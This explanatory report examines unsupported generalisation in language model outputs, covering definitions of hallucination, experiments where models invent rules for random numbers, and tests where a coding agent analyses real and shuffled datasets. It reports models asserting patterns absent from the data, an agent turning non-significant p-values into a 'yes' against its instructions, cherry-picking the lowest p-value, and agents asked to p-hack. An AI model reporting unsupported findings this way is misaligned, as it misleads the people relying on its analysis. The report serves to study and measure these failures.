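# Premature abstraction and unsupported synthesis in language model outputs

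## What counts as claiming an unestablished pattern

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. People use these models to summarise reports, sort survey replies, interpret sensor readings and write up research. Most of this work requires general statements, since a summary that only repeated its input would not save time. Sometimes, though, a model makes a statement about a class, trend, cause or rule that goes beyond what the available observations justify. This fault is called *unsupported generalisation* here, and it can occur even when every particular in the text is correct.

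Researchers have no common name for claiming an unestablished pattern. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, took their term from Francis Bacon's idols of the tribe, while Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, use "epistemic overreach". A related but older concept from informal logic is the hasty generalisation, which *Skeptik* (2025), a system for flagging weak arguments in journalism, defines as a general statement "based on a small or unrepresentative sample". That definition covers bad sampling, but it leaves out cases where a model infers a rule from data that contains none, or makes a claim too vague for any sample to support or undermine.

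### Observations, claim and support

A model claims an unestablished pattern when it makes a general claim from observations without support, meaning whatever would entitle someone with those observations to assert the claim. The model can report the observations perfectly and still lack that support. Whether the claim is true is a separate question, because an unsupported claim may turn out to be true by luck and even a well-supported one may turn out to be false.

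*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) represents a claim as a hypothesis *h* with a strength *s*, a boundary of applicability *b* and a modal status *m*, such as possible, supported or demonstrated. For example, one writer might claim that late delivery possibly damaged trust among a few customers, and another that a study has demonstrated this for all of them. The second writer needs much more evidence for the same hypothesis. A writer who lacks the evidence can often keep the hypothesis but lower the strength, narrow the boundary or change "demonstrated" to "possible".

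Support also comes in degrees. *RIGOURATE* (2026) compares the claims in scientific papers with the evidence in the same papers and scores, on a continuous scale, how far each claim's wording exceeds its evidence. Many real cases belong in its middle category, "partially overstated", which covers claims with some parts that the evidence supports and others that go beyond it.

### Three complaints about late delivery

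Suppose a model receives three customer complaints. One parcel came six days late, a birthday present missed the birthday, and a sofa has still not arrived a week after the promised date. A manager wants the finding in one sentence, and the model writes:

> Customers are losing trust in the company.

Three people wrote in, and each had a late order. But the sentence is about customers in general, describes a change over time, and concerns trust, which none of the three mentioned. Supporting it would require a sample of customers, measurements from at least two dates, and some measure of trust.

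The same input could produce a different error:

> One customer cancelled her subscription after her parcel came six days late.

No complaint mentions a subscription, so the subscription is a *fabricated detail*, a particular fact, quotation or source that the model made up. Anyone can find it quickly by checking the three messages. Searching them for the words "losing trust" would be much less conclusive, because a general claim does not have to appear word for word in its evidence.

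A third output is harder to catch than either:

> The complaints reflect a deeper tension between the company and the people it serves.

It is difficult to say what would count against the claim of a "deeper tension". Even if complaints fell next month or orders rose, the tension might be hidden or still building. Until somebody specifies what it would look like in the records, no observation supports or undermines the claim.

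Even if the model's claim had covered only complaints, three out of three about lateness would not support "most complaints are about late delivery." Assume the three are a random sample from a large pool of complaints, and let *p* be the share of the pool that is about lateness. The chance that all three are about lateness is *p*³, which falls to 5% when *p* is the cube root of 0.05, or about 0.37. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the share is therefore about 37%, which is less than half. Five complaints out of five would raise the bound to about 55%. To claim at the same confidence level that at least 90% of complaints are about lateness, the model would need 29 out of 29.

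The calculation depends on how the complaints were sampled. If a manager picked the three because they were the angriest, or if all three arrived in the week of a snowstorm, the bound does not apply. Complaints also provide no information about the customers who did not complain, however many the model reads. A shop with three late parcels in forty orders could send the model the same messages as a shop with three in forty thousand.

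### Absent patterns, narrower patterns and vague claims

All three complaints concern lateness, which is a real pattern, but the model mistakenly generalized beyond it. In other cases there is no pattern. Ishikawa and colleagues gave models lists of numbers that a program had picked at random, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49, and asked for the rule. A model that supplies a rule has not described how the numbers arose.

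Each case needs a different correction. When the pattern is narrower than the claim, the correction is usually to add a *scope qualifier*, wording that limits a finding to its sample, time, place or conditions, as in "All three complaints received this week concerned late delivery." When there is no pattern, as with a rule for random numbers, a qualifier doesn't help and the model has to withdraw the claim. A vague claim has to be rewritten so that it could be shown to be false before anyone can check whether the pattern is absent, narrow or as broad as claimed.

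Two further terms describe how a model makes this error. *Premature abstraction* is stating a general rule before gathering or checking the observations that would support it. *Unsupported synthesis* is presenting a statement as the combined meaning of several sources or data points that, taken together, do not support it. The sentence about trust is an unsupported synthesis of three complaints. If the model had access to the company's order records but wrote the sentence without opening them, the sentence is also a premature abstraction.

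### Two meanings of hallucination

Many readers would call all of this hallucination, and whether they are right depends on whose definition they use.

In everyday use, *hallucination* refers to false or invented output. Merriam-Webster's entry gives "a plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI algorithm, and illustrates it with a remark about AI making things up. When the Cambridge Dictionary added an AI sense of *hallucinate*, the University of Cambridge (2023) explained that such a system "produces false information" and mentioned a US law firm whose use of ChatGPT led to fictitious cases in court. The cancelled subscription is a hallucination in this sense. The sentence about trust is not clearly one, because it invents no event and might even be true, although it might still count as "misleading" under Merriam-Webster's definition.

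The technical usage, which grew out of research on automatic summarising, is broader. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted any part of a summary that the input document does not support as hallucinated, even if it was true. They exempted paraphrase and anything a reader could infer from the document. A journalist's own summary of an article about the London mayoral election correctly gave the year as 2016, but this counted as a hallucination because the article never gave the year. Using this definition, human annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, adopted a similar standard, "unfaithful to the provided source content". They separated *intrinsic* hallucinations, which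 contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. "Customers are losing trust in the company" is a clear example of an extrinsic hallucination.

Later definitions have not converged:

- Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, measure hallucination by inconsistency with the input or the training data, and treat factual accuracy as a separate problem. Hallucinated text can be true on their account, and false text can be free of hallucination if the training data were out of date.
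- Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work with "plausible falsehoods", while noting the common alternative of text without grounding in the training data or the prompt.
- Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, require the evaluator to specify a reference world, such as a document or a database, and to mark each claim true, false or unknown against it. Only the false ones are hallucinations. With the three complaints as the reference world, the claim about trust comes out as unknown and escapes.

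What counts also depends on the task. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) treats any content not grounded in the input as a hallucination in tasks such as translation or faithful summarising, where the output should stay within the input. A model asked to speculate about the complaints would have more room to go beyond them.

The broad definition counts different kinds of error together. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) had people mark the errors in summaries of everyday conversations. In one conversation, Greg asks Betsy to collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son", which is plausible but was never stated. About 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca, were inferences of this type, against 1% for BART, an older summarising model,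 and the automatic error detectors available at the time detected them poorly. These models are long out of date, and "their son" is a claim about one particular family, so the percentages cannot be used as a rate of unsupported generalisation. They do show that an overall hallucination rate can hide a large shift from one kind of error to another. Ferracane and colleagues also doubted that every such inference is a fault. Guessing at a family tie in small talk may be reasonable, but guessing that a patient has diabetes because the doctor discussed blood sugar is more serious.

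From here on, this report uses *hallucination* in its everyday sense, for which *fabricated detail* is the more exact term, and treats unsupported generalisation as a different fault. Under the broad technical definition, unsupported generalisation would be a kind of hallucination, and classifying it that way would not change the evidence. This report separates the two because checks for one can miss the other. A common way to check a text is to split it into small factual statements and verify each. A memo might read, "Three customers complained this week. All three orders were late. Trust is hard to win back." Each sentence could pass, and the manager reading it would still believe that the company is losing its customers' trust. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) uses "misleading" for this situation, in which the content is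 factually correct but its implied meaning is false or unsupported.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, accepts that these methods have a real limit, because splitting a claim may preserve its truth but lose what a reader would infer from the whole. The objection is weaker for arithmetic claims. VeriFin, a system in the survey that checks financial claims against filed data, accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92. Citation checks have a similar limit. *CalBrief* (2026), a small benchmark for scientific briefings, notes that neither verifying a fixed claim nor requiring sources for a text checks the strength and scope of newly written conclusions.

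### When a bold generalisation is legitimate

Generalising is still often necessary. Ishikawa and colleagues point out that practical tasks seldom come with complete procedures, so whoever carries them out has to form hypotheses and act on them. A model that told the manager only that "three people complained about late delivery" would have been accurate but not very helpful. Wording can also be too cautious. In the CalBrief pilot, which covered 96 conclusions from 16 sets of papers, an explicit policy for matching wording to evidence proved systematically too conservative.

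A writer can make a generalisation as bold as they like if they mark it as a conjecture and include a test. The model might have written: "Late deliveries may be costing the company repeat business. If so, customers whose last order came late should reorder less often than customers whose order came on time. Six months of order records would show whether they do." This is in one respect bolder than the sentence about trust, because it names a cause, but the manager knows that it is a conjecture and how to check it. A lower reorder rate would not prove the cause, since remote addresses might have both late parcels and few repeat orders. But if both groups reordered at the same rate in a large enough set of records, that would be strong evidence against the conjecture.

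A hedge is less useful when it comes with no way to test the claim. "Customers may be losing trust" tells the manager very little because it is nearly impossible to get wrong. Liu and colleagues insist that evaluators distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true", and their definition excludes the hedged version unless it includes something falsifiable, such as a probability of 70%. Framing can also cancel a hedge. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* distinguishes the literal claim from the implied one, which a title, a figure or a press release can make much broader. Most readers of a memo headed "Customers losing trust" will take away the stronger claim, even if the fourth paragraph includes a "may".

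### Ways to test for the fault

Researchers have approached the problem in four main ways. One is to give the model *null data*, which they have generated or scrambled so that it contains no real relation. Any pattern the model then reports is false or due to chance. The result is clear because nobody has to decide how much support is enough, but this test only catches claims about patterns that are absent. Another approach is for claims that are broader than the pattern behind them. Researchers can compare the model's statement with its source and check whether the model kept the qualifiers that limit the scope.

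Researchers can also apply a rubric, a fixed list of questions about each output. One question in Zhu and colleagues' rubric is whether an explanation draws a broad conclusion about a person from a limited window of evidence. People can answer such questions, and so can a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's output against a question or rubric. A model judge can grade thousands of outputs, but it may share the weakness being tested.

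The remaining approach is to study the *trace*, the recorded sequence of a model's reasoning steps, actions and observations during a task. This is most useful with an *agent*, a language model that uses tools and reads their results in a loop. A finished report can look the same whether the agent checked its rule or guessed it, but premature abstraction is visible in the trace.

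## Patterns reported in random number series

Ishikawa and colleagues used lists of random numbers, the simplest form of null data, to look for a tendency that Bacon described in *The new Organon* in 1620. Bacon thought that the human understanding supposes "more order and regularity in the world than it finds". His examples were the belief that all heavenly bodies move in perfect circles and the addition of fire to the elements to make a set of four. He traced such errors to human nature and so called them idols of the tribe, the tribe being mankind.

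### The experiment

Ishikawa and colleagues prepared 724 series of whole numbers in eight categories and showed the models five terms of each. The series in three categories follow clear rules. Arithmetic series add the same number each time (8, 9, 10, 11, 12), geometric series multiply by the same number (3, −6, 12, −24, 48), and difference series have steps that grow by a fixed amount (4, 7, 11, 16, 22). Three more categories contain nearly ordered series, built in the same ways but with one term off by one, as in 8, 10, 10, 11, 12. The last two categories contain 100 series each, one of random increasing numbers and the other of random numbers between 1 and 99.

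The five models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview Thinking, and Meta's Llama 3.3. o3, o4-mini and Gemini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The prompt was to explain "the regularity" in one sentence, and the models gave 3,620 answers. o3 graded each answer as the rule behind the series, a different rule consistent with the numbers, an incorrect rule, or a statement that the series was random. Both kinds of correct rule counted as successes, as did "random", except in the three categories with a clear rule.

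All five models scored 100% on arithmetic series. Their average was 98.8% on geometric series and 26.8% on random ones. The scores on random series were 52% for o3, 43% for o4-mini, 31% for Gemini, 8% for GPT-4.1 and 0% for Llama 3.3.

Even these rates are generous, because a rule counted as a success if it did not contradict the five numbers. For example, a program randomly picked the series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, and o3 answered that the numbers in odd positions fall by 27 each time and those in even positions rise by 24. This counted as a success because the rule fits all five numbers.

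Ishikawa and colleagues also report how often each model called a series random, and o3 did so for 28 of the 100 random series. It succeeded on 52, so about 24 of its answers were rules that happened to fit, and the other 48 were rules that did not. If every rule offered for random numbers counts as an unsupported claim, o3 failed on 72% of the series instead of 48%. By the same measure, the five models failed on an average of 87%.

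o3 both wrote the 48 wrong rules and judged them to be wrong. It did the judging separately, with a prompt that included how the series had been generated, so its verdicts don't show what it had worked out when it wrote the rules. Ishikawa and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their finding when they conclude that o3 produced false patterns even where it recognised them as incorrect. The verdicts do suggest that o3 could have caught most of these errors by checking.

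Several of the published errors are easy to catch by hand. For 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 proposed reversing the digits of each number and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. Reversing 54 and adding 29 gives 74, but reversing 74 and subtracting 29 gives 18 instead of 24. GPT-4.1 described 5, 8, 14, 24, 31 as alternately adding 3 and 6, which works for the first three terms and then gives 17 instead of 24. Both are small examples of premature abstraction, since each rule fits the opening terms but fails on later ones in the series the model was given.

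### Why a rule that fits is not enough

The series 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 is the paper's example of random numbers. o4-mini correctly identified 33 as 3 × 11, 51 as 3 × 17, and 9 and 25 as the squares of consecutive odd numbers. It then incorrectly described the multiples of three and the squares as alternating, and 11 and 17 as successive primes, although 13 lies between them.

Gemini produced a rule that does fit. The series starts with 2 and 33, and from the third term on, term *n* is the square of 2*n* − 3, plus two if *n* is odd and at least five. This gives 9, 25 and 51. However, the first two terms are simply listed in the rule, and the extra two is a correction to get the fifth term right.

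Anyone can produce a fitting rule for any five numbers, because exactly one polynomial of degree four or less passes through them. To find it for this series, take the differences between neighbouring terms, then the differences between those, and so on:

| Row | Values |
|---|---|
| Series | 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 |
| First differences | 31, −24, 16, 26 |
| Second differences | −55, 40, 10 |
| Third differences | 95, −30 |
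| Fourth difference | −125 |

The first number in each row gives the formula, where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *m*:

*a*(*n*) = 2 + 31(*n* − 1) − 55·C(*n* − 1, 2) + 95·C(*n* − 1, 3) − 125·C(*n* − 1, 4)

If the fourth difference stays at −125, the next third difference is −155, the next second difference is −145 and the next first difference is −119, so the polynomial predicts a sixth term of 51 − 119 = −68. Gemini's rule, which fits the first five terms equally well, predicts 81. The program drew its random series from the numbers 1 to 99, so −68 is impossible and 81 has a one in 99 chance of being correct.

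The polynomial fits easily because it has five adjustable coefficients for five numbers, which leaves no term to test it. In a five-term arithmetic series, the first two terms fix the starting point and the step, so the other three test the rule. Random numbers from 1 to 99 would pass that test at most once in 970,299 tries. o3's rule for 86, 24, 59, 48, 32 uses four terms to set two starting points and two steps, leaving only one to test it. About one random series in 200 would pass by luck, and a model can try many other kinds of rule. o3 and o4-mini tried many, including rules based on atomic numbers, tarot, football players and telephone country codes.

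*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives a stricter condition for when a few terms justify a rule. All rules that reproduce the terms and are close to the shortest possible length must continue the series in the same way. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail this condition. "The *n*th letter *n* times" continues with c, while "one a, then two of each later letter" continues with d, and the two rules are about the same length. The condition implies that the best rule must be shorter, by a margin, than a plain list of the terms. The polynomial for 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 fails this requirement because it is longer than the list.

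Ishikawa and colleagues asked only for descriptions, so their test could not show whether a rule that fit the given terms would also predict the next ones. This limitation also affects the nearly ordered series. For 6, 14, 23, 30, 38, o4-mini answered that the steps cycle through 8, 9 and 7, and the researchers accepted this answer as valid. That rule gives 47 as the next term, but the series actually adds 8 each time, with a single error in the third term, so the next term is 46.

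Models that can test their own predictions often choose tests that their rule is likely to pass. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and let them propose further triples to find it. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" and tried only triples like 8, 10, 12 would keep hearing yes. Eleven language models played similar games of up to 45 turns. Qwen3-32B, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, proposed about seven triples that agreed with its current guess for every one that contradicted it, and found the rule in 41% of games. In the six models run with step-by-step reasoning, instructions to consider opposites or a second, complementary rule raised average success from 42% to 56%. These games always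 have a rule to find, so the typical error is a rule that is too narrow.

### Permission to answer "random"

A fair objection to the first experiment is that the prompt presupposes a regularity. Someone given the same instruction in an exam will assume there is an answer and look for it, and the one-sentence limit leaves little room to dispute the question. This would explain why a model offers a rule at all, but it explains less well why the model offers a rule that the fourth number contradicts.

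Ishikawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that allowed the model to answer that the series was random if it found no significant regularity. Average success on random series rose from 26.8% to 78.0%. Combining their success rates with how often each model answered "random" gives the following breakdown per 100 random series:

| Model | Original prompt: "random" / fitting rule / wrong rule | "Random" allowed: "random" / fitting rule / wrong rule |
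|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 / 3 / 92 | 83 / 0 / 17 |
| o3 | 28 / 24 / 48 | 87 / 7 / 6 |
| o4-mini | 14 / 29 / 57 | 93 / 4 / 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 / 14 / 69 | 30 / 0 / 70 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 86 / 0 / 14 |

The wording of the question caused much of the error in four of the models. With the new wording, Llama 3.3 gave a wrong rule 14 times in 100, down from every time. This suggests that the model can tell random numbers from ordered ones, and it fits the suspicion that models learn to answer rather than abstain. Gemini was the exception, because it answered "random" more often but still gave nearly the same number of wrong rules.

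Allowing models to answer "random" left success rates the same or slightly higher on series with a clear rule. Nearly ordered series remained difficult, with averages between 45% and 54%, and even that improvement came partly from the scoring, which counts "random" as a success in this category. With the original prompt, o4-mini gave a valid rule for 64 of the 100 nearly ordered difference series. When it was allowed to answer "random", it gave a valid rule for only 27 and called 59 random, yet its official success rate rose from 64% to 86%. A difference series with one wrong term is not random, so in many cases the model had replaced a usable description with a false claim that the series had no pattern.

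Ishikawa and colleagues connect the poor results on nearly ordered series to Bacon, since models seem more likely to impose a pattern when the numbers almost have one. Some of the errors seem to fit this explanation. For example, o3 described 1, 9, 17, 25, 32 as "simply an arithmetic progression" that adds eight, although the last step is seven. Gemini correctly described 1, −5, 25, −125, 626 as powers of −5, except that the fifth term is one too high. The comparison with random series is uneven, though, because the single word "random" is enough to describe a random series, while a good description of a nearly ordered one has to include both the rule and the exception.

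### Hypotheses the observations do not need

A model can also explain every observation correctly and then add unnecessary rules. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested for this with small fictional worlds. In one, David and Brian are sorples, all sorples are dropants, all dropants are gompers, and Angela is a gomper. All three individuals are rainy. The expected hypothesis is that every gomper is rainy. One model added that every dropant is rainy, which already follows because all dropants are gompers.

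Sun and Saparov scored answers in three ways. Weak accuracy requires the hypotheses to explain all the observations, while strong accuracy requires an exact match with the simplest set. Quality is the average number of times each hypothesis is used to explain the observations, divided by the same average for the simplest set. Suppose the simplest set has three hypotheses and each is used three times, for an average of 3. A model that offers five hypotheses, used 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, has an average of 2, so its quality is 2/3. When three people picked the best of three candidate answers to each of 100 questions, the quality measure matched their majority choice 79% of the time.

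Models did well when a single hypothesis was missing and the categories had only one level, with weak and strong accuracy both above 80%. They did much worse when several hypotheses were missing and the hierarchy was deeper. A revised version of the study includes GPT-5.4, which often had near-perfect weak accuracy in the simpler worlds. Its strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the worlds became more complex. Unnecessary hypotheses were the most common error at every depth.

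The simplest hypothesis can still have little support. "Every gomper is rainy" is the simplest one here, but it rests on three individuals, and the world contains several kinds of gomper that nobody has observed. It is fine as a hypothesis, which is what the task asks for. A model that stated it as a finding would be making an unsupported generalisation, but would still get full marks under Sun and Saparov's scoring.

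### How far the results reach

The number-series results come from five models released by early 2025, two prompts and an imperfect judge, o3. Before the main experiment, Ishikawa and colleagues compared o3's grades with their own on 21 answers, excluding vague ones. o3 chose the same grade for 17, and only one of its four errors confused an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one. One such error in 21 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 24%. An error rate that high could change the order of o3 and o4-mini, but it could hardly turn Llama 3.3's 0% into a good score. The study had no human participants, so it cannot establish whether the models report more false patterns than people do.

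Newer models have taken related tests, but not this one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 were among twelve models that had to predict the next five terms of the series in Hernández-Orallo's test. They did worse as the rules became more complex, but all the series had rules, so the test cannot show whether a model would claim to find a rule in random data. In HYDRA, a later test that Todo co-authored, six models had to propose hypotheses about realistic situations and ways to verify them. Between 74.3% and 90.3% of the answers met the test's requirements, but language models also wrote the situations and graded the answers.

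Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, compared nine models, up to GPT-5.2, with 100 people for each task. In one task, participants read about the good and bad behaviour of two animal communities and chose a teammate from one of them. The larger community had 18 good and 8 bad acts, and the smaller one had 9 good and 4 bad, the same ratio. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, and GPT-5.2 chose it 12% of the time.

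Choosing the larger community isn't necessarily a mistake. A Bayesian who initially treats every rate of good behaviour as equally likely would estimate 67.9% for the larger community and 66.7% for the smaller, because there is more evidence about the larger one. Participants also had to choose, and Mai and colleagues discarded refusals, so a correct answer that there was no difference would not have counted. One of their controls partly addresses the first point. When they changed the larger community's record to 16 good and 8 bad acts, the same calculation gave the smaller one a higher estimate, but GPT-5.2 chose it only 31% of the time.

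Another task in the same study is closer to the fault this report describes. Participants rated how strongly two events were connected, such as a surge of emails and a later promotion decision, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 labelled "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24. Some rating above 4 may be reasonable, since the scenarios were written to be suggestive. GPT-5.2 also responded to evidence. Its average fell to 2.55 when the order of events was evidence against a connection. With direct proof of a connection, its average was 6.98, not much higher than for the ambiguous version.

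## Effects reported in shuffled data

The models that claimed to find rules in random numbers had only the numbers to look at. An agent that can write and run code could test a pattern before reporting it, which should make unsupported claims easier to avoid. To test this, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, gave OpenAI's coding agent GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether gender affects the approval of mortgage applications. The agent analysed the data and gave an explanation and a score from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes").

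The agent answered each question 100 times using the real data and 100 times using null data, which the researchers made by shuffling every column independently. The shuffled mortgage data has the same number of women and approvals as the real data, but the approvals are no longer matched to the people who received them. Any remaining relation is due to chance, so the correct answer is "no".

Every run also included one of five changes that should not affect a competent analyst. The researchers added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic labels, shuffled the column names, or began the question by stating a strong belief that the answer was "yes" or that it was "no". Shuffled names could understandably mislead a human too, since an analyst who trusts the label "gender" would analyse the wrong column. But the type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in scores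 on any dataset.

### The Yes check and the Overlap check

The first check, called the Yes check, is a bootstrap test of whether the agent's average score on the real data is reliably above 50. A program draws 100 scores at random from the 100 real-data scores, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. It repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these means that are 50 or lower, with a small correction so that it is never exactly zero. A dataset passes if the p-value is below 0.05. The check measures how consistently the agent leans towards "yes", but not the evidence in the data, because an agent that always answered 60 would pass with any dataset.

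The Overlap check would catch that agent. The program smooths the scores into two curves, f_alt for the real data and f_null for the shuffled data, each with a total area of 1. It then calculates the area that the curves share:

OVL = ∫ min(f_alt(x), f_null(x)) dx, for x from 0 to 100

The result is 0 if the curves do not overlap and 1 if they are identical. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2, a threshold that users can change. As a simplified example with only two categories, suppose 70% of the scores on real data and 5% of those on shuffled data are above 50. The curves then share 5% above 50 and 30% at or below it, for an overlap of 0.35.

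Two of the datasets show why Rewolinski and colleagues use both checks. The mean score was 53.5 for the mortgage question and 55.8 for the question of whether a lower student-teacher ratio in California schools is associated with higher academic performance. Both pass the Yes check. The overlap was 0.102 for mortgages and 0.280 for schools, so only the mortgage data passes both checks. The researchers conclude that the agent's "yes" about schools may not be grounded in the data.

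The averages suggest a different explanation, that the main problem was the agent giving conflicting answers about real data rather than seeing an effect in noise. Shuffling lowered the mean score by 39 points for schools and by only 24 for mortgages, so the agent responded more strongly to the real schools data, but its scores on that data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19.9. On the shuffled schools data, the mean was 17.3 and the standard deviation 11.1. By Cantelli's inequality, no more than about 10% of such scores can be 50 or higher, so most of the 0.280 overlap must come from runs that answered "no" with the real data.

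The mortgage result is also less secure than passing the checks suggests. With the same mean and spread but 25 runs instead of 100, the p-value would have been about 0.15. In a stricter comparison, Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the shuffled data with synthetic data in which the other columns explained 1% of the variation in the outcome. The mortgage data then no longer passed both checks, and neither did data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin.

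### Results for the eleven datasets

| Question | Mean, shuffled data | Mean, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
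| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which monkey group wins a contest? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
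| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on the majority vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

Rewolinski and colleagues summarise these results as six datasets for which a "yes" is not well supported. But the agent's average answer was "no" for five of them, so it did not usually make an unsupported claim. Some of these answers may have been too cautious. The title of the original 2008 study of the monkey contests states that location outweighs the advantage of numbers, which suggests that the agent missed a real effect.

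The agent's average answer was also "no" on all 11 shuffled datasets. The five models in the number-series experiment did much worse, offering a rule for 87% of random series on average. Because the models and tasks differed too, the gap can't be attributed to the statistical tools alone.

Relying on a single run is more worrying. For each of the 11 questions, at least one run on the real data gave a "yes", so someone who asked once could receive a polished report affirming something that the agent usually denies. For eight of the datasets, five to ten runs reproduced the 100-run verdict more than 95% of the time. For the schools dataset, it took about 50 runs to reproduce the verdict even half the time. The mortgage verdict settled only at around 100 runs, and since the 100-run verdict was the standard for comparison, nobody knows whether another 100 runs would give the same verdict.

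Two or three runs can be misleading. If every score happens to be above 50, every bootstrap mean is too, and the p-value is about 0.0001 no matter how weak the agent's real tendency is.

### How shuffled data produced a "yes"

The agent sometimes answered "yes" on shuffled data, and Rewolinski and colleagues traced the vast majority of these answers to two errors. One was misreading statistical significance. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if no real relation exists, so a high p-value means there is little evidence of a relation. In a shuffled version of the data on affairs, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair. The agent's two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, but it concluded that having children is associated with fewer affairs and gave a score of 80, although it had been instructed to answer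 "no" if the results were not consistently significant.

This is an unsupported generalisation that needs no fabricated detail, since every percentage and p-value in the explanation could be correct.

The other error was to run several tests and base the answer on the one with the lowest p-value. For the shuffled chimpanzee data, one model gave p-values of 0.31 for age, 0.14 for help and 0.012 for sex, while a second model found no significant effects. The agent called this "a weak yes" and gave a score of 60. But about one test in 20 on null data will have a p-value below 0.05, so an agent that runs enough tests will usually get at least one such result.

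Kucharski describes an everyday example in *The era of the statisticAIn?*. He gave the coding agent Claude Code a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. It compared all pairs of variables and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer monthly leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. The pattern may be real, but the p-value is weak evidence for it because the agent searched every pair. Ten unrelated variables would form 45 pairs, with about a 58% chance of at least one p-value that low, assuming independent tests.

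Rewolinski and colleagues also looked at which steps of an analysis varied most between runs. They used a different agent system for this, and GPT-5-mini judged how similar the steps were. The choice of main variables varied least and the final conclusion varied most. Similarity scores for such different steps may not be fully comparable, but the result fits the examples, in which the agent ran reasonable tests and then drew the wrong conclusion.

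### Self-assessment and human analysts

Asking an agent how stable its answer is would take less computation than running it 100 times. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore had a second copy of the agent review each analysis and estimate how many of 100 reruns, with slightly different reasonable decisions, would give a higher score. The estimates mostly stayed between 30 and 70, and their correlation with the actual share of runs that scored higher was 0.34 for real data and 0.18 for shuffled data. Reading an analysis was therefore a poor way to judge its stability. The reviewer was not allowed to run any analysis of its own, and an agent that could test the conclusion might do better.

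*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths (2026)* proposes measuring a similar quantity by experiment. Its *m-value* is the chance that a randomly chosen analysis of the same data would lead to a claim at least as strong as the published one. Agents estimate it by running many plausible analyses and recording the results. A low m-value would mean that most of the plausible analyses give a weaker result.

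Human analysts also disagree about the same data. The question about red cards comes from a study in which 29 teams analysed one dataset, and 20 found significant evidence of bias while nine did not. Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score the 29 reports on the agent's scale. Of the human analyses, 76% scored above 50, compared with 86% of the agent's. With only 29 human reports, this difference could easily be due to chance. The human scores were spread more evenly, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40.

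GPT-5.2-Codex's mean score was 64 for the real red-card data and 23 for the shuffled data. The dataset is famous, so the model may have read about the study in training, but an agent that only repeated the published answer would have scored about the same on both.

### Agents asked for a particular answer

In the runs described so far, the agent had a reason to prefer a positive result only when the run began with a leading statement. Researchers often have such a reason. *Intelligence Without Integrity (2026)* distinguishes an analyst who fails to find the truth from one who lets something other than the evidence influence the conclusion. Misreading a p-value of 0.87 is the first kind of failure, while *p-hacking* (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, then reporting that one) is usually the second.

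*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, February 2026) reports 640 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex reanalysed four published papers with null results. Both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results and called it misconduct. Rewolinski and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that agents need guardrails to stop people from using them to p-hack.

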